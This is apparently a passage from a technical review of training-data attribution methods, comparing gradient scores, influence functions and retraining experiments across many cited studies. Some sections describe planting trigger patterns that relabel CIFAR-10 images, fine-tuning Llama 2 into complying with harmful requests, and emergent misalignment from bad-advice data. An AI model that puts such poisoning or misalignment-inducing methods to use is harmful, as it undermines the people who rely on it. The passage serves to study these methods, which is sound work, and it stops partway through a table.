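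For comparison, Nadaf patched all 64 blocks in each of two models, replacing their activations on the preferred response with those on the rejected one. The rank correlations between the sizes of the attributions and the patching effects were:

| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

The three most negative values are statistically significant, but each correlation comes from a single pair of responses. The significance tests cover only the 64 blocks on that pair, so they don't show whether another pair would give the same result. The study's total of about 695 pairs per model applies to other experiments.

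Attribution and patching are likely to disagree somewhat even without redundancy. On the helpfulness pair, Skywork's last MLP block had the largest attribution (5.60), while its first MLP block had the largest patching effect (30.31). The first block affects the reward through everything that follows it, and a direct decomposition leaves out these indirect effects. Attribution patching would include them, so this comparison doesn't show that attribution patching fails.

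Nadaf argues that late blocks have little effect under patching because parallel paths compensate for them. But no block comes after the last MLP to compensate for its removal. Its output may have been similar for both responses, in which case swapping one output for the other would change little. This explanation holds if the attribution of 5.60 describes one response and not the difference between the two.

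Redundancy, layer depth, parameter scale, missing indirect effects and label residuals can all make a gradient score differ from an ablation result. A low correlation between the two is therefore not evidence that training frequency or label consistency distorted the score.

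## Mislabelled and poorly fitted training examples

Label residuals were one of several possible reasons why gradient rankings of model components disagreed with ablation. They are harder to avoid when ranking training examples, because the residual is a factor in the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the parameters. In the one-word spam filter, this made the total gradient of the ten genuine emails containing "prize" as large as that of the ninety spam emails. Image networks trained on some mislabelled images show a similar balance.

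### Equal totals from unequal groups

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained networks on three datasets of small images after changing 10% of the labels to random wrong classes. They summed the loss gradients separately for the mislabeled and clean images, then measured the length of each sum in every layer. The two lengths were nearly the same, although there were nine times as many clean images.

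Maini and colleagues infer that a mislabeled image's gradient is about ten times as large as a clean image's. That estimate assumes that the gradients line up equally well within each group. Random wrong labels probably pull the parameters in many directions, in which case the ratio between individual gradients is even larger.

The two totals also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact opposites, was below −0.75 in every layer for most of the period in which the network was learning the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that learning the wrong labels interferes with learning the right ones. But some balance of this kind is unavoidable near an optimum. If $g_c$ and $g_m$ are the totals for the clean and mislabeled images, then

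$$\big|\,\|g_c\| - \|g_m\|\,\big| \le \|g_c + g_m\|$$

The right-hand side is the length of the gradient for the whole training set, which is zero at an optimum if there is no penalty on the weights. The two totals must then be equal and opposite however the images are divided. Two random halves of the training set would also balance, but both totals would be short because the wrong labels in each half would mostly cancel against clean images in the same half. The equality is therefore little evidence about wrong labels. Stronger evidence is that the separate totals were much longer than the total for the whole training set.

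The balance did not hold at every noise rate. On CIFAR-10, the total for mislabeled examples was only slightly smaller than the total for clean examples when 1% of the labels were wrong, but much larger when 99% were wrong. The inequality above implies that the gradient for the whole training set was large at 99%, so the network was far from an optimum for at least part of training.

Maini and colleagues found the same pattern without artificial errors. They divided the images by a consistency score, which estimates how reliably a network classifies an image after training without it. The atypical images had about the same total gradient as the much larger group of typical ones. An image that fits its correct label poorly can therefore have as large a gradient as a mislabeled one.

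### Where networks store the wrong labels

No layer received much more gradient from mislabeled images than from clean ones, which counted against the earlier belief that networks memorize unusual examples in their last few layers. Maini and colleagues then tested individual layers by intervening on them.

In one experiment, researchers took a trained network and replaced one layer's weights with that layer's weights from earlier in training. They could rewind the final layers to a point when the whole network gave fewer than 20% of the mislabeled images their assigned labels, with little effect on how often the trained network predicted those labels. Some other layers mattered more. Which ones depended on the type of network, but they were largely the same layers that mattered for clean images.

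In a second test, they reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the rest of the network and retrained that layer on clean images only. For most layers, accuracy on the mislabeled images, measured against their wrong labels, returned to nearly 100%. The retrained layer had not been trained on those labels since its reset, so the other layers must have held the necessary information. If accuracy doesn't recover, the result is weaker evidence, because the layer might have settled on a different solution. For example, when they retrained one layer of a network for handwritten digits, accuracy on the mislabeled images rose above 70% but ended below 10%.

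Both the gradients and the interventions show that the last layers are not special. They give different results for how much each layer matters, because mislabeled images had large gradients even in layers that the network could relearn without those images. The gradients showed where the wrong labels were driving weight updates, but not which layers the memorized predictions depended on.

Maini and colleagues also removed channels, the units of a convolutional network, one at a time in an order chosen by gradient until the prediction for an image changed. This took an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a clean one. They conclude that a few channels, scattered over many layers, store each memorized example. But the rest of the network may still favor the true class, so that a small disturbance restores the correct prediction. The count would then measure how weakly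 the network predicts the wrong label rather than how few channels store the example.

A change to the training procedure gave clearer evidence that memorization *can* be confined to particular channels. Each image had its own small set of channels, which were active only when the network was training on that image. Switching off all these channels after training lowered accuracy on mislabeled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3% to 3.1%, and on clean training images from 99.9% to 90.8%. Accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Ordinary training doesn't impose this separation, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks store wrong labels in the same way.

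### Scores for difficult examples

Some researchers use gradient size directly to choose training data. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed two scores for an example with input $x$ and label $y$:

$$\text{GraNd} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta L(x, y)\| \qquad\qquad \text{EL2N} = \mathbb{E}\,\|p - y\|$$

Here $p$ is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and $y$ is a matching list with 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. The averages are over several networks trained from different random starts. GraNd is a gradient norm, and EL2N extends the label residual to more than two classes. For the spam filter, which has two classes, EL2N is $\sqrt{2}$ times the residual, or 0.14 for a spam email containing "prize" and 1.27 for a genuine email containing it.

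The argument for GraNd concerns a single training step. Leaving an example out of that step changes how fast the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times the omitted example's gradient norm. This is only an upper limit, and Paul and colleagues note that examples with large gradients may contribute little if those gradients cancel. The opposing totals in Maini's networks are a case of this cancellation.

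Wrong labels raise EL2N, as expected from its formula. Paul and colleagues shuffled the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 images. These images tended to score higher than the others, and higher than they had with their original labels. The images themselves had not changed, so the increase came from the labels and from training on them.

High-scoring examples are useful for training, but those with the very highest scores can lower accuracy. A network trained on only the highest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 was as accurate as one trained on all of it. But when Paul and colleagues kept 40% of the images, the best selection excluded about 500 of the highest-scoring ones, and more when some labels were wrong. This doesn't show that the excluded examples had little influence, because an example with a large influence can also lower accuracy.

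Comparing EL2N with memorization values comes closer to testing reliance. These values, taken from earlier work by other researchers, measure how much a network's prediction for a training image changes when that image is left out of training. Paul and colleagues found no apparent correlation between the two for the 1,015 CIFAR-100 images with available values. Those images are a small part of CIFAR-100, and the values cover only each image's effect on its own prediction. Still, if poor fit were a good guide to reliance, some relationship should have appeared.

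The original version of the paper also reported that GraNd could select useful examples before any training. In 2023, Kirsch reproduced most of the paper's results but not this one. According to the corrected paper, he traced the error to a bug in Flax, a software library for neural networks. In the corrected experiments, scores from before training perform poorly. This makes sense because the starting weights contain no information about the labels, so an image's average score at that point should not depend on its label. Paul and colleagues also tried three scores that omit the label, and none did significantly better than choosing images at random, even after 20 epochs of training. The label-based scores therefore seem to be useful because of the residual.

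### Why poorly fitted examples dominate influence rankings

GraNd and EL2N give each example one score. An influence function scores a training example separately for each test example, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, set out the general form. Suppose we give a training example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average loss. At the new optimum the gradient must again be zero, so the change in the parameters approximately satisfies

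$$H\,\Delta\theta + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(z) = 0$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for $\Delta\theta$ and multiplying by the gradient of the test loss gives the rate at which the test loss changes with $\epsilon$:

$$I(z_{\text{test}}, z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Removing one of $N$ training examples corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$.

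With two classes, $\nabla_\theta L(z) = (p-y)\nabla_\theta f(z)$, so we can separate the score into a residual, $p-y$, and a relevance term that depends on how the two examples' logits respond to the parameters. Suppose one training email is almost a copy of the test email. Its relevance is 1, but the filter fits it well, so its residual is 0.02 and the product is 0.02. A mislabeled email with almost nothing in common with the test email has a relevance of 0.05 and a residual of 0.9, so its product is 0.045. The mislabeled email ranks higher, and it may also do so for many unrelated test emails.

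The curvature term can offset part of this effect. If a word occurs in only one training email, the curvature for its weight comes from that email alone and equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the label's probability under the model. Dividing the residual by the curvature gives 1.01 if $p$ is 0.99, and 2 if it is 0.5. In large models $H$ may have no inverse, so researchers add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal, a step called damping. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two results become 0.09 and 1.43. Damping therefore widens the gap from about twofold to about sixteenfold, which restores much of the poorly fitted email's advantage.

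A test by Li and colleagues is consistent with a few examples dominating every ranking. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, then searched for the most influential training example behind each harmful answer. Random choice would pick a harmful example 8% of the time. The plain gradient product did so in 0.1% of cases, and two approximations to the influence function did so in 0.3% and 7.3%. The two lowest rates are so far below chance that they suggest the same harmless examples repeatedly ranked first. Poor fit is one possible reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. With a second model, Mistral, the three methods picked a harmful example in 10% to 21% of cases. The harmful examples did matter as a group, because Llama 2 complied with about 90% of new harmful requests after fine-tuning on the mixture and with fewer than 1% after fine-tuning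 on harmless examples alone. But that comparison doesn't show which single example most influenced a particular answer.

### Subtracting the score from before fine-tuning

The derivation above requires a model at its optimum, but fine-tuning a language model rarely ends there. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, correct for this in two steps. Let $\psi_0(z)$ be the gradient dot product between a training example and a test example before fine-tuning, and $\psi_i(z)$ the same product after epoch $i$. The corrected score is

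$$S(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\psi_i(z) - \psi_0(z)$$

where $N$ is the number of epochs. The average smooths out differences in how well the model fits the data at each stage, which Wu and colleagues call denoising. The subtraction, which they call debiasing, removes whatever the base model's score already contained. If one example goes from 5 before fine-tuning to an average of 5.2, and another from 0.1 to 1.5, the raw average ranks the first higher and the corrected score ranks the second higher.

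To test the method, the researchers planted errors in XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. For instance, they replaced "England" with "China" in the summaries half of the time. They made three other similar substitutions, altering about 2% of the examples in total. They then fine-tuned three language models with about seven billion parameters each and used the attribution scores to trace the resulting mistakes. They also subtracted the scores for outputs without the mistake, following an earlier method.

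The results below are for Llama 2 and the England substitution. BM25 is a standard measure of shared vocabulary and uses no gradients.

| Method | AUROC (%) | Correct among the top 500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 93.5 | 71.0 |
| Without averaging | 84.8 | 45.8 |
| Without subtraction | 67.9 | 15.8 |
| BM25 | 78.4 | 50.8 |

Most of the method's improvement came from the subtraction. Across all 12 combinations of model and substitution, the full method averaged an AUROC of 89.6%, compared with 74.4% for BM25. (The paper's headline average of 91.64% matches the results for Llama 2 alone.) Three existing gradient methods did worse than BM25 in every combination.

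The gain is large, but it doesn't show that the method removed the effect of poor fit in particular, because the base model's score also reflects other things, such as shared vocabulary. Each altered summary was also a kind of mislabeled example. If poor fit always raised gradient scores, the uncorrected methods should have found these summaries easily. They may have failed because only a word or so in each summary was wrong, so the error contributed little to the whole gradient.

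The subtraction could also remove real influence. If the model learns a summary almost completely in the first epoch, that summary may have a large score before fine-tuning and a small average score afterwards. Its corrected score would then be negative, even though it helped to change the model. The test can't reveal such mistakes because it measures whether the method finds altered summaries, not what happens when the model is retrained without them.

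### Dividing by the gradient norm

Another correction, which Barshan and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the size of the training gradient. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, still use it to find the sentences from which language models learn grammar. Their score is

$$r(z) = \frac{q^{\top} B\, g}{\sqrt{g^{\top} B\, g}}$$

where $g$ is the gradient for the training example, $q$ is the gradient of the behavior under study and $B$ approximates the inverse of $H$. The denominator is the length of $g$, adjusted for curvature. Doubling $g$ doubles the top and the bottom, so the score stays the same, which keeps sentences with large gradients from dominating the ranking.

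For a model with one logit, normalization cancels the size of the residual and leaves only its sign. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) describes the normalized score as independent of the label in this case, and suggests that this is why it selects fewer outliers and mislabeled examples. In the example above, if the logit gradients of the two training emails are equally long, their normalized scores are in the ratio 1 to 0.05, and the near-copy ranks first.

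Dai and colleagues confirmed that the sentences with the highest normalized scores matter, since retraining without them lowered accuracy more than retraining without randomly chosen similar sentences. But they didn't retrain without the sentences with the highest unnormalized scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether dividing by the norm helped.

### Whether the large influence is real

Mislabeled examples may rank highly because they change the model more. They do in the one-word filter, where retraining showed that a genuine email containing "prize" has about nine times the effect of a spam email containing it. Every email containing the word has the same logit gradient, so the normalized score gives all 100 emails scores of the same size and removes this difference. Koh and Liang's results for handwritten digits also support keeping the residual when measuring the effect of removing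 one example.

The residual is a less reliable guide to an example's influence when the model is not at an optimum. Partway through training, a large residual may mean only that the network hasn't learned the example yet. By the end, the network may have memorized a mislabelled example so well that the example's residual is close to zero, even though the network would probably predict the true class if trained without it. The raw score could therefore overstate an example's influence partway through training and understate it at the end.

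Experiments by Tailor and colleagues suggest that scores that don't use labels can still identify important groups of examples. Their method estimates how much more uncertain a prediction would be if a group of training examples were missing, using gradients of logits rather than losses. To test it, they removed the highest-ranked images, retrained, and counted the test images that were classified correctly before the removal but not after. On photographs of clothing, removing the images ranked highest by their method caused more errors than using an influence function or any other method they tried, however many images were removed. On CIFAR-10, their method did about as well as TRAK, the best of the existing methods.

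However, Tailor and colleagues considered only training images with the same label as the test image. This restriction supplied the label information that the scores lack, and it excluded images whose wrong labels put them in another class. Neither they nor Dai and colleagues compared mislabeled examples' raw and normalized scores with the effect of retraining without each example. That comparison would show how much of the residual's contribution is real influence.

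Another of their experiments shows that a wrong label doesn't always produce a high gradient score. They added a small pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, using a different pattern for each original class, and relabelled each altered image as the next class. The trained network almost always gave the wrong class to new images with one of these patterns. For each new image, a good score should rank the 50 training images with the same pattern highest. A plain gradient product put 1% of them in its top 50, the same as random choice, while an influence function put 6% there and the label-free score put all of them there. One likely reason is that each pattern always went with the same wrong label, so the network learned it easily and the altered images had small residuals. The random errors in Maini's experiments were not consistent in this way, and the network had to memorize them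 one by one.

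## Separating factors in language-model training data

A researcher can mislabel an image without changing the image, but in language-model training text, the properties of interest usually occur together. For example, questions that test factual knowledge often have four lettered options, and a sentence that names a country's capital also repeats the country's name. A high gradient score for such an example might be due to the knowledge, the letters or the name. Several studies from 2026 separate these properties by rewriting the data, or by removing some of it and retraining.

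### The same questions in seven answer formats

LESS (Xia and colleagues, 2024) selects fine-tuning examples from a larger pool by ranking them on the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of examples from a target task. Xia and colleagues hold that gradients identify examples that use the reasoning skills the task needs, but other researchers have found that gradients mostly reflect the form of the answer. Form and content usually go together in benchmarks, so both views can explain the same results. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) varied form and content independently in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*.

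They took questions from five benchmarks, which cover trivia, reading comprehension, school math, science and predicting the output of code. They wrote each benchmark's questions in seven answer formats. Two formats require a judgment (True/False or Yes/No). Four require a choice among four options, labeled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4. The last requires the answer in JSON, a structured data format. Each pairing of a benchmark with a format is a dataset of 64 examples, which makes 35 datasets. Two datasets can share just the task or just the format.

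For each example $z$, Kim and colleagues computed the gradient $g(z)$ of the loss on the answer. They left out the model's input and output token tables, so that two answers with the same tokens would not look similar for that reason alone. If dataset $A$ contains the examples $a_1, \dots, a_{64}$ and dataset $B$ contains $b_1, \dots, b_{64}$, their similarity is the average cosine over all pairs:

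$$\hat c(A,B) = \frac{1}{64^2}\sum_{i=1}^{64}\sum_{j=1}^{64}\cos\big(g(a_i),\, g(b_j)\big)$$

This average is low when the gradients within each dataset vary a lot, even if both datasets push the model in the same general direction. To correct for that, Kim and colleagues also measured the average cosine between different questions within each dataset, $c_A$ and $c_B$, and divided:

$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A c_B}}$$

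For example, if the averages within the two datasets are 0.04 and 0.09 and the average between them is 0.024, the corrected similarity is $0.024/0.06 = 0.4$. If each gradient consists of a direction common to its dataset plus independent noise, as the correction assumes, this is the cosine between the two common directions.

Datasets with different tasks but the same class of format (judgment, four options or JSON) had a corrected similarity near 0.4. Datasets with the same task but different classes of format had a similarity near zero. The 280 pairs that shared neither averaged −0.001, and none exceeded 0.03. The pattern held in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early in pretraining until after instruction tuning. Datasets with options labeled 1–4 were also similar to datasets with options labeled A–D, so the similarity doesn't require identical answer tokens.

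### What the averages keep and discard

Averaging gradients keeps whatever is consistent across a dataset. In a set of multiple-choice questions, every gradient pushes the model toward answering with a letter, but the letter varies by question. Suppose each gradient has a format component of 1 and an answer component that is equally likely to be $+2$ or $-2$. Two examples with the same answer have a cosine of 1, and two with opposite answers have a cosine of $(1-4)/5 = -0.6$. The average cosine is 0.2 both within and between datasets of this kind, so two such datasets have a corrected similarity of $0.2/0.2 = 1$. They look identical, although the answer component accounts for 80% of every gradient's squared length.

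The result therefore concerns what all the examples in a dataset have in common. If every math question used the same skill and the gradients reflected it, averaging should also preserve that shared component. The near-zero similarity is evidence against that combination. But the measure could easily miss a link between two versions of one question, because two datasets from the same benchmark form 4,096 pairs of examples, and at most 64 of those pairs concern the same question.

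Input fit remains uncontrolled. Taking the cosine removes the length of each gradient, and with it the overall size of the label residual, but not the residual's direction. Suppose a model tends to answer in a sentence and the dataset requires a letter. Training on any example will then move probability from sentences to letters, whatever the question is about. Kim and colleagues didn't report how probable the models found the answers, so a poor fit to the format could have produced some of the alignment. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in instruction-tuned models, which were probably trained on such formats.

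The datasets were equal in size, but the design did not control how often each format had occurred in the models' earlier training.

### Matching formats in a released selection

Kim and colleagues also examined examples that Xia and colleagues had selected with LESS. LESS selected 5% of a pool of 270,679 examples for each of three target benchmarks: MMLU (knowledge of many subjects), BBH (hard reasoning tasks) and TydiQA (questions in several languages). The pool contained no data from the targets. In the table, the over-selection factor is a format's share of the selection divided by its share of the pool. The last column gives the format's share of the selection, calculated by multiplying the factor by the pool share.

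| Target | Format of the target's answers | Share of pool | Over-selection | Implied share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 | about 3% |
| BBH | Written-out reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 | about 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 | about 48% |

For every target, LESS favored the target's own format more than any other. This pattern was stable over three runs. The format labels are approximate, since they come from a set of rules that agreed with manual labels on 27 of 30 examples. The factor for BBH falls to 1.7 if every example from a source devoted to written-out reasoning is classified as written-out reasoning.

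Only about 3% of the examples LESS selected for MMLU have lettered answers, so an exact match of format can't explain most of the selection. Long answers make up 68% of the pool but only about 14% of the selection. Most of the selected examples must therefore have yes-or-no answers, short answers or written-out reasoning, which together make up 31% of the pool. The length of the answer may matter as much as its format.

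The pool doesn't separate format from content the way the 35 datasets do. Short answers make up 54% of one of its sources and 4% of another, so a preference for the first source's content would also look like a preference for short answers.

Kim and colleagues limit their conclusion to how to interpret the scores. They don't dispute the gains from LESS, and they note that training on examples in a matching format often improves benchmark results. A high score for an example in a matching format could therefore correctly predict the effect of training on it. Format is a confound only if it raises the score without raising the effect of training, and testing that requires retraining.

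### Removing a property and retraining

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every training example they could find that had a chosen property, then trained a second model on the rest. If the original model handled a test item correctly and the second did not, they took the removed examples to be the source of that ability. They then checked whether influence scores for those items ranked the removed examples highly.

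Their models followed the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and had 125 or 356 million parameters. One was trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and the others on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text.

Four of the properties were grammatical. The test items were minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in the property, and a model got a pair right if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The table shows the results for the largest corpus, with an example pair for each property. "Lost" is the number of pairs that only the full model got right, and "gained" is the number that only the second model got right.

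| Property | Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy after removal | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The queen admired herself / himself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Words that need a negation or question | She hasn't left yet / She has left yet | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There were few guests / There were all guests | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
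| Word order after "which" | Which songs did she sing? / Which did she sing songs? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |

Removal brought accuracy on three of the properties down to about chance (50%) or below, but barely affected accuracy on the quantifiers. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that their filter missed some quantifier sentences and that quantifiers are easy to learn. In a hand-checked sample, the filter caught 78% of the sentences it should have.

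The other setting used factual statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". A fact counted as learned only if the model chose the right answer from a list under all three wordings of the question. The researchers kept only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences. For each fact the model had learned, they removed all of these sentences. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that named it alone.

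This worked less well. The Wikipedia model had learned 659 of 3,221 facts. The model trained after the removal did not learn 261 of these but learned 158 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers. With fewer mentions of Warsaw, for instance, a model might be more likely to choose Prague as the Czech capital. But they trained only one pair of models for each setting, with the text in a different order for each model. Chance differences between training runs would produce both losses and gains, so many of the 261 lost facts may not have depended on the removed sentences. The grammatical losses are more convincing because they far outnumber the gains.

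### Gradient scores and word matching

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three gradient methods, all of which scale gradients to unit length. GradSim takes the cosine between two gradients and ignores the curvature of the loss. TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients of the training and test examples, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer. They used BM25, which measures shared vocabulary, as the baseline.

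They scored each training sentence $z$ against both members of a minimal pair, $s^+$ (correct) and $s^-$ (incorrect), and subtracted:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

A training sentence about queens gets a high score for both "The queen admired herself" and "The queen admired himself". Subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the effect of the words they share, so the remaining difference should reflect the pronoun.

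For the largest Common Corpus model, the next table shows what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. It covers only the items that the model lost after the removal.

| Property | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Words that need a negation or question | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Word order after "which" | 37% | 15% | 50% |

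K-FAC was the best gradient method for all four. Sindlinger and colleagues describe GradSim as consistently the weakest, but it did better than TrackStar on questions with "which". For facts, TrackStar was slightly ahead of K-FAC. The best result for facts was only 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

Word matching did as well as the best gradient method on "which" questions, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, and did worse on the other properties. The 100% score is less impressive than it sounds, because only the words that differ between the two sentences matter after the subtraction. The researchers had used a list of reflexive pronouns to decide which sentences to remove, so searching for pronouns such as "herself" would find them.

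The gradient methods' successes may also depend heavily on shared words. Among the sentences K-FAC retrieved that showed the same rule as the test sentence, 96% of those for reflexive pronouns also contained the same pronoun. The same word appeared in 89% of those for quantifiers and 79% of those for words like "yet".

Some retrieved sentences that look like failures may have influenced the model. For a test sentence about a boy who hurt himself, K-FAC might retrieve one about a boy who hurt his knee. That sentence has no reflexive pronoun, but it can still teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine forms. Such sentences made up more of the results for reflexive pronouns as the corpus grew, and K-FAC's precision for that property was much higher in the models trained on less text. Corpus size made little difference for the other properties. The experiment can't show whether the related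 sentences mattered, because they were in both models' training data.

If influence scores reflect what a model depends on, they should identify the removed sentences more often for items that the model learned from them than for other items. This was nearly always true for K-FAC, but for reflexive pronouns and "which" questions, it identified sentences with the property at nearly the same rate whether or not the answer depended on them. Attribution maps similarly highlighted hospital tags in networks that did not use them.

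The subtraction also needs an incorrect counterpart for each sentence, which an investigator may not have. Using only the correct sentence gave similar results for facts, quantifiers and "which" questions, but clearly worse results for reflexive pronouns and words like "yet".

### How often a fact occurs

Frequency affects whether these models learn a fact. The Wikipedia model learned 20.5% of the facts whose entities appeared together in at least ten sentences, and the reported totals imply that it learned about 8% of the others. Frequent facts also tend to concern well-known places and people, whose names are easier to guess, so frequency may not explain the whole difference.

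There is less evidence on influence scores. Among the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each Wikipedia fact, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that sentences with a single entity are far more common. If they were 100 times as common, a sentence with both entities would still be about 29 times as likely to reach the top ten. The high share of single-entity sentences is therefore not evidence that frequency inflates those sentences' scores.

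The study doesn't compare scores for facts that occur ten times with those for facts that occur thousands of times. In the one-word spam filter, each email containing "prize" mattered less as the word became more common, and scaling gradients to unit length would hide this. The scores in this study could hide the same effect, but testing this would require retraining without individual sentences.

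Scaling gradients to unit length also seems to favor very short texts. Of the top-ranked sentences, 22% had no finite verb, and most of these were fragments that mentioned a correct entity, such as a place name followed by a date. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that a single mention makes up more of the gradient when the sentence contains little else. The scaling limits the effect of a large label residual but makes the scores depend on length.

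Consistency was not controlled, and it varied between properties. "Himself" nearly always refers to someone male, while "Paris" appears alongside many different countries and people. This may be one reason removal had a clearer effect on grammar than on facts.

### Training on each tenth of a ranking

Retrieval tests measure whether a method finds examples with a known property. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) instead ranked examples that all had the same obvious flaw and tested whether the ranking predicted behavior. They fine-tuned language models on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

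To define the behavior, they sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another language model grade them. They weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between its grade and the average for that question, then combined the weighted gradients. Harmful and harmless answers therefore counted in opposite directions, which removed features common to both, much as a minimal pair does. They ranked each training example by the cosine between its gradient and the combined gradient, with a correction for curvature.

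The researchers then divided the career examples into ten equal groups by rank and trained separate models on each group. Compared with a random tenth, the highest-ranked tenth raised the rate of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points, and the lowest-ranked tenth lowered it by about 20. The rate generally fell across the whole ranking, though not at every step. Ranking the examples with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful content, gave a similar but mostly weaker trend.

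Each filtering experiment used 12 training runs, so chance is less of a concern here than in the removal of facts. The result is direct evidence that the scores predict the effect of groups of examples. Poor fit doesn't seem to explain the result, because Paulo and colleagues found that neither an example's loss nor its length predicted the effect well.

Differences between models' scores are also evidence against an explanation based only on the data. Every model was given the same bad advice, so each pattern's frequency and consistency in that data were the same for all of them. Yet when the researchers filtered the examples before training OLMo, OLMo's own scores generally worked better than other models' scores. On the career and education data, some models' rankings were negatively correlated with each other, while repeated runs of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. However, the models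 were pretrained on different text, so a pattern could still have been common for one and rare for another.

Sorting examples into tenths also changes how often a phrase appears in each group. If 5% of examples contain a phrase and all of them land in the top tenth, half of that group contains it. Training on that group therefore tests the effect of the phrase at ten times its frequency in the full dataset. The change in behavior was smaller when Paulo and colleagues kept most of the data. Removing the top 20% lowered the rate of harmful answers from 45% to 40%, and removing the bottom 20% raised it to almost 55%.

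Differences in how much the models learned may also have contributed. The share of bad answers on the subject of the training data fell from about 95% to just under 80% when models were trained on only the lowest-ranked 20% of examples. Those examples taught even the intended bad advice less effectively, which may partly explain their weaker effect on other subjects.

Retrieval and influence need separate tests. On a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the gradient scores. But filtering by the gradient scores changed the models' behavior at least as much as filtering by WildGuard did.

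### Scores for a concept

If gradient similarity follows the wording or format of a test answer, one remedy is to stop using the answer's loss. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace it with a direction inside the model that represents a concept, such as malice or flattery. Let $a(x)$ be the model's activation at one layer for a test input $x$, and $v$ the concept's direction. The score of a training example $z$ is

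$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta\big(v \cdot a(x)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

This measures the example's effect on the concept's activation, whereas an ordinary influence function measures the example's effect on the probability of particular words. It also removes the label residual from the test side of the calculation. The training side still uses the gradient of the loss, so each training example's residual and format can still affect the score.

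In one example, a model fine-tuned on malicious opinions answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence linked it to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, most of them from the malicious half of the data. Incidental words may have large residuals because they are unexpected, which would give them too much weight in the ordinary score.

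Kowal and colleagues checked the rankings by retraining on four datasets of opinions, medical advice, computer code and math solutions, each half ordinary and half harmful or mistaken. On all four, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced malice more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. The two methods use the same training gradients and differ only in how they represent the behavior, but on three of the datasets their rankings correlated at only about 0.4. The choice of test quantity therefore strongly affects which examples appear influential.

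Concept Influence had a smaller advantage over ordinary influence functions on a set of real conversations, where the researchers tried to keep examples that made a model better at following instructions without making it more malicious. Ordinary influence functions did slightly better when the researchers kept very little data, though the difference was within the margin of error, and Concept Influence did better once they kept more than 10%. A simpler method, which compares each example's activation with the concept direction and uses no gradients, beat both. It was about 20 times faster, but it sometimes failed completely when the training data was unlike the test questions, as with the math mistakes.

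None of these tests varied answer format separately from meaning, or changed how often a concept occurred in training. A concept direction can also reflect surface features of the text used to find it. If the malicious examples used to find a direction are blunter or shorter than the harmless ones, the direction may partly represent bluntness or length, and blunt or short training examples could score highly without being malicious.

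## What the experiments hold fixed and how to separate all three factors

Most of the main experiments control at least one of the three factors, but none varies all three while measuring reliance on the inputs it scores. The last column of the table lists the factors that each experiment neither varied separately nor held fixed.

| Experiment | Varied | Held fixed | Measure of reliance | Left open |
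|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels (Adebayo and colleagues) | Label consistency | Images, and so the frequency of shapes | None | Fit |
| Watermarks (Clark and colleagues) | Consistency, 80% or 50% | Frequency, 50% | Accuracy when the watermark's link to the class changes | Fit |
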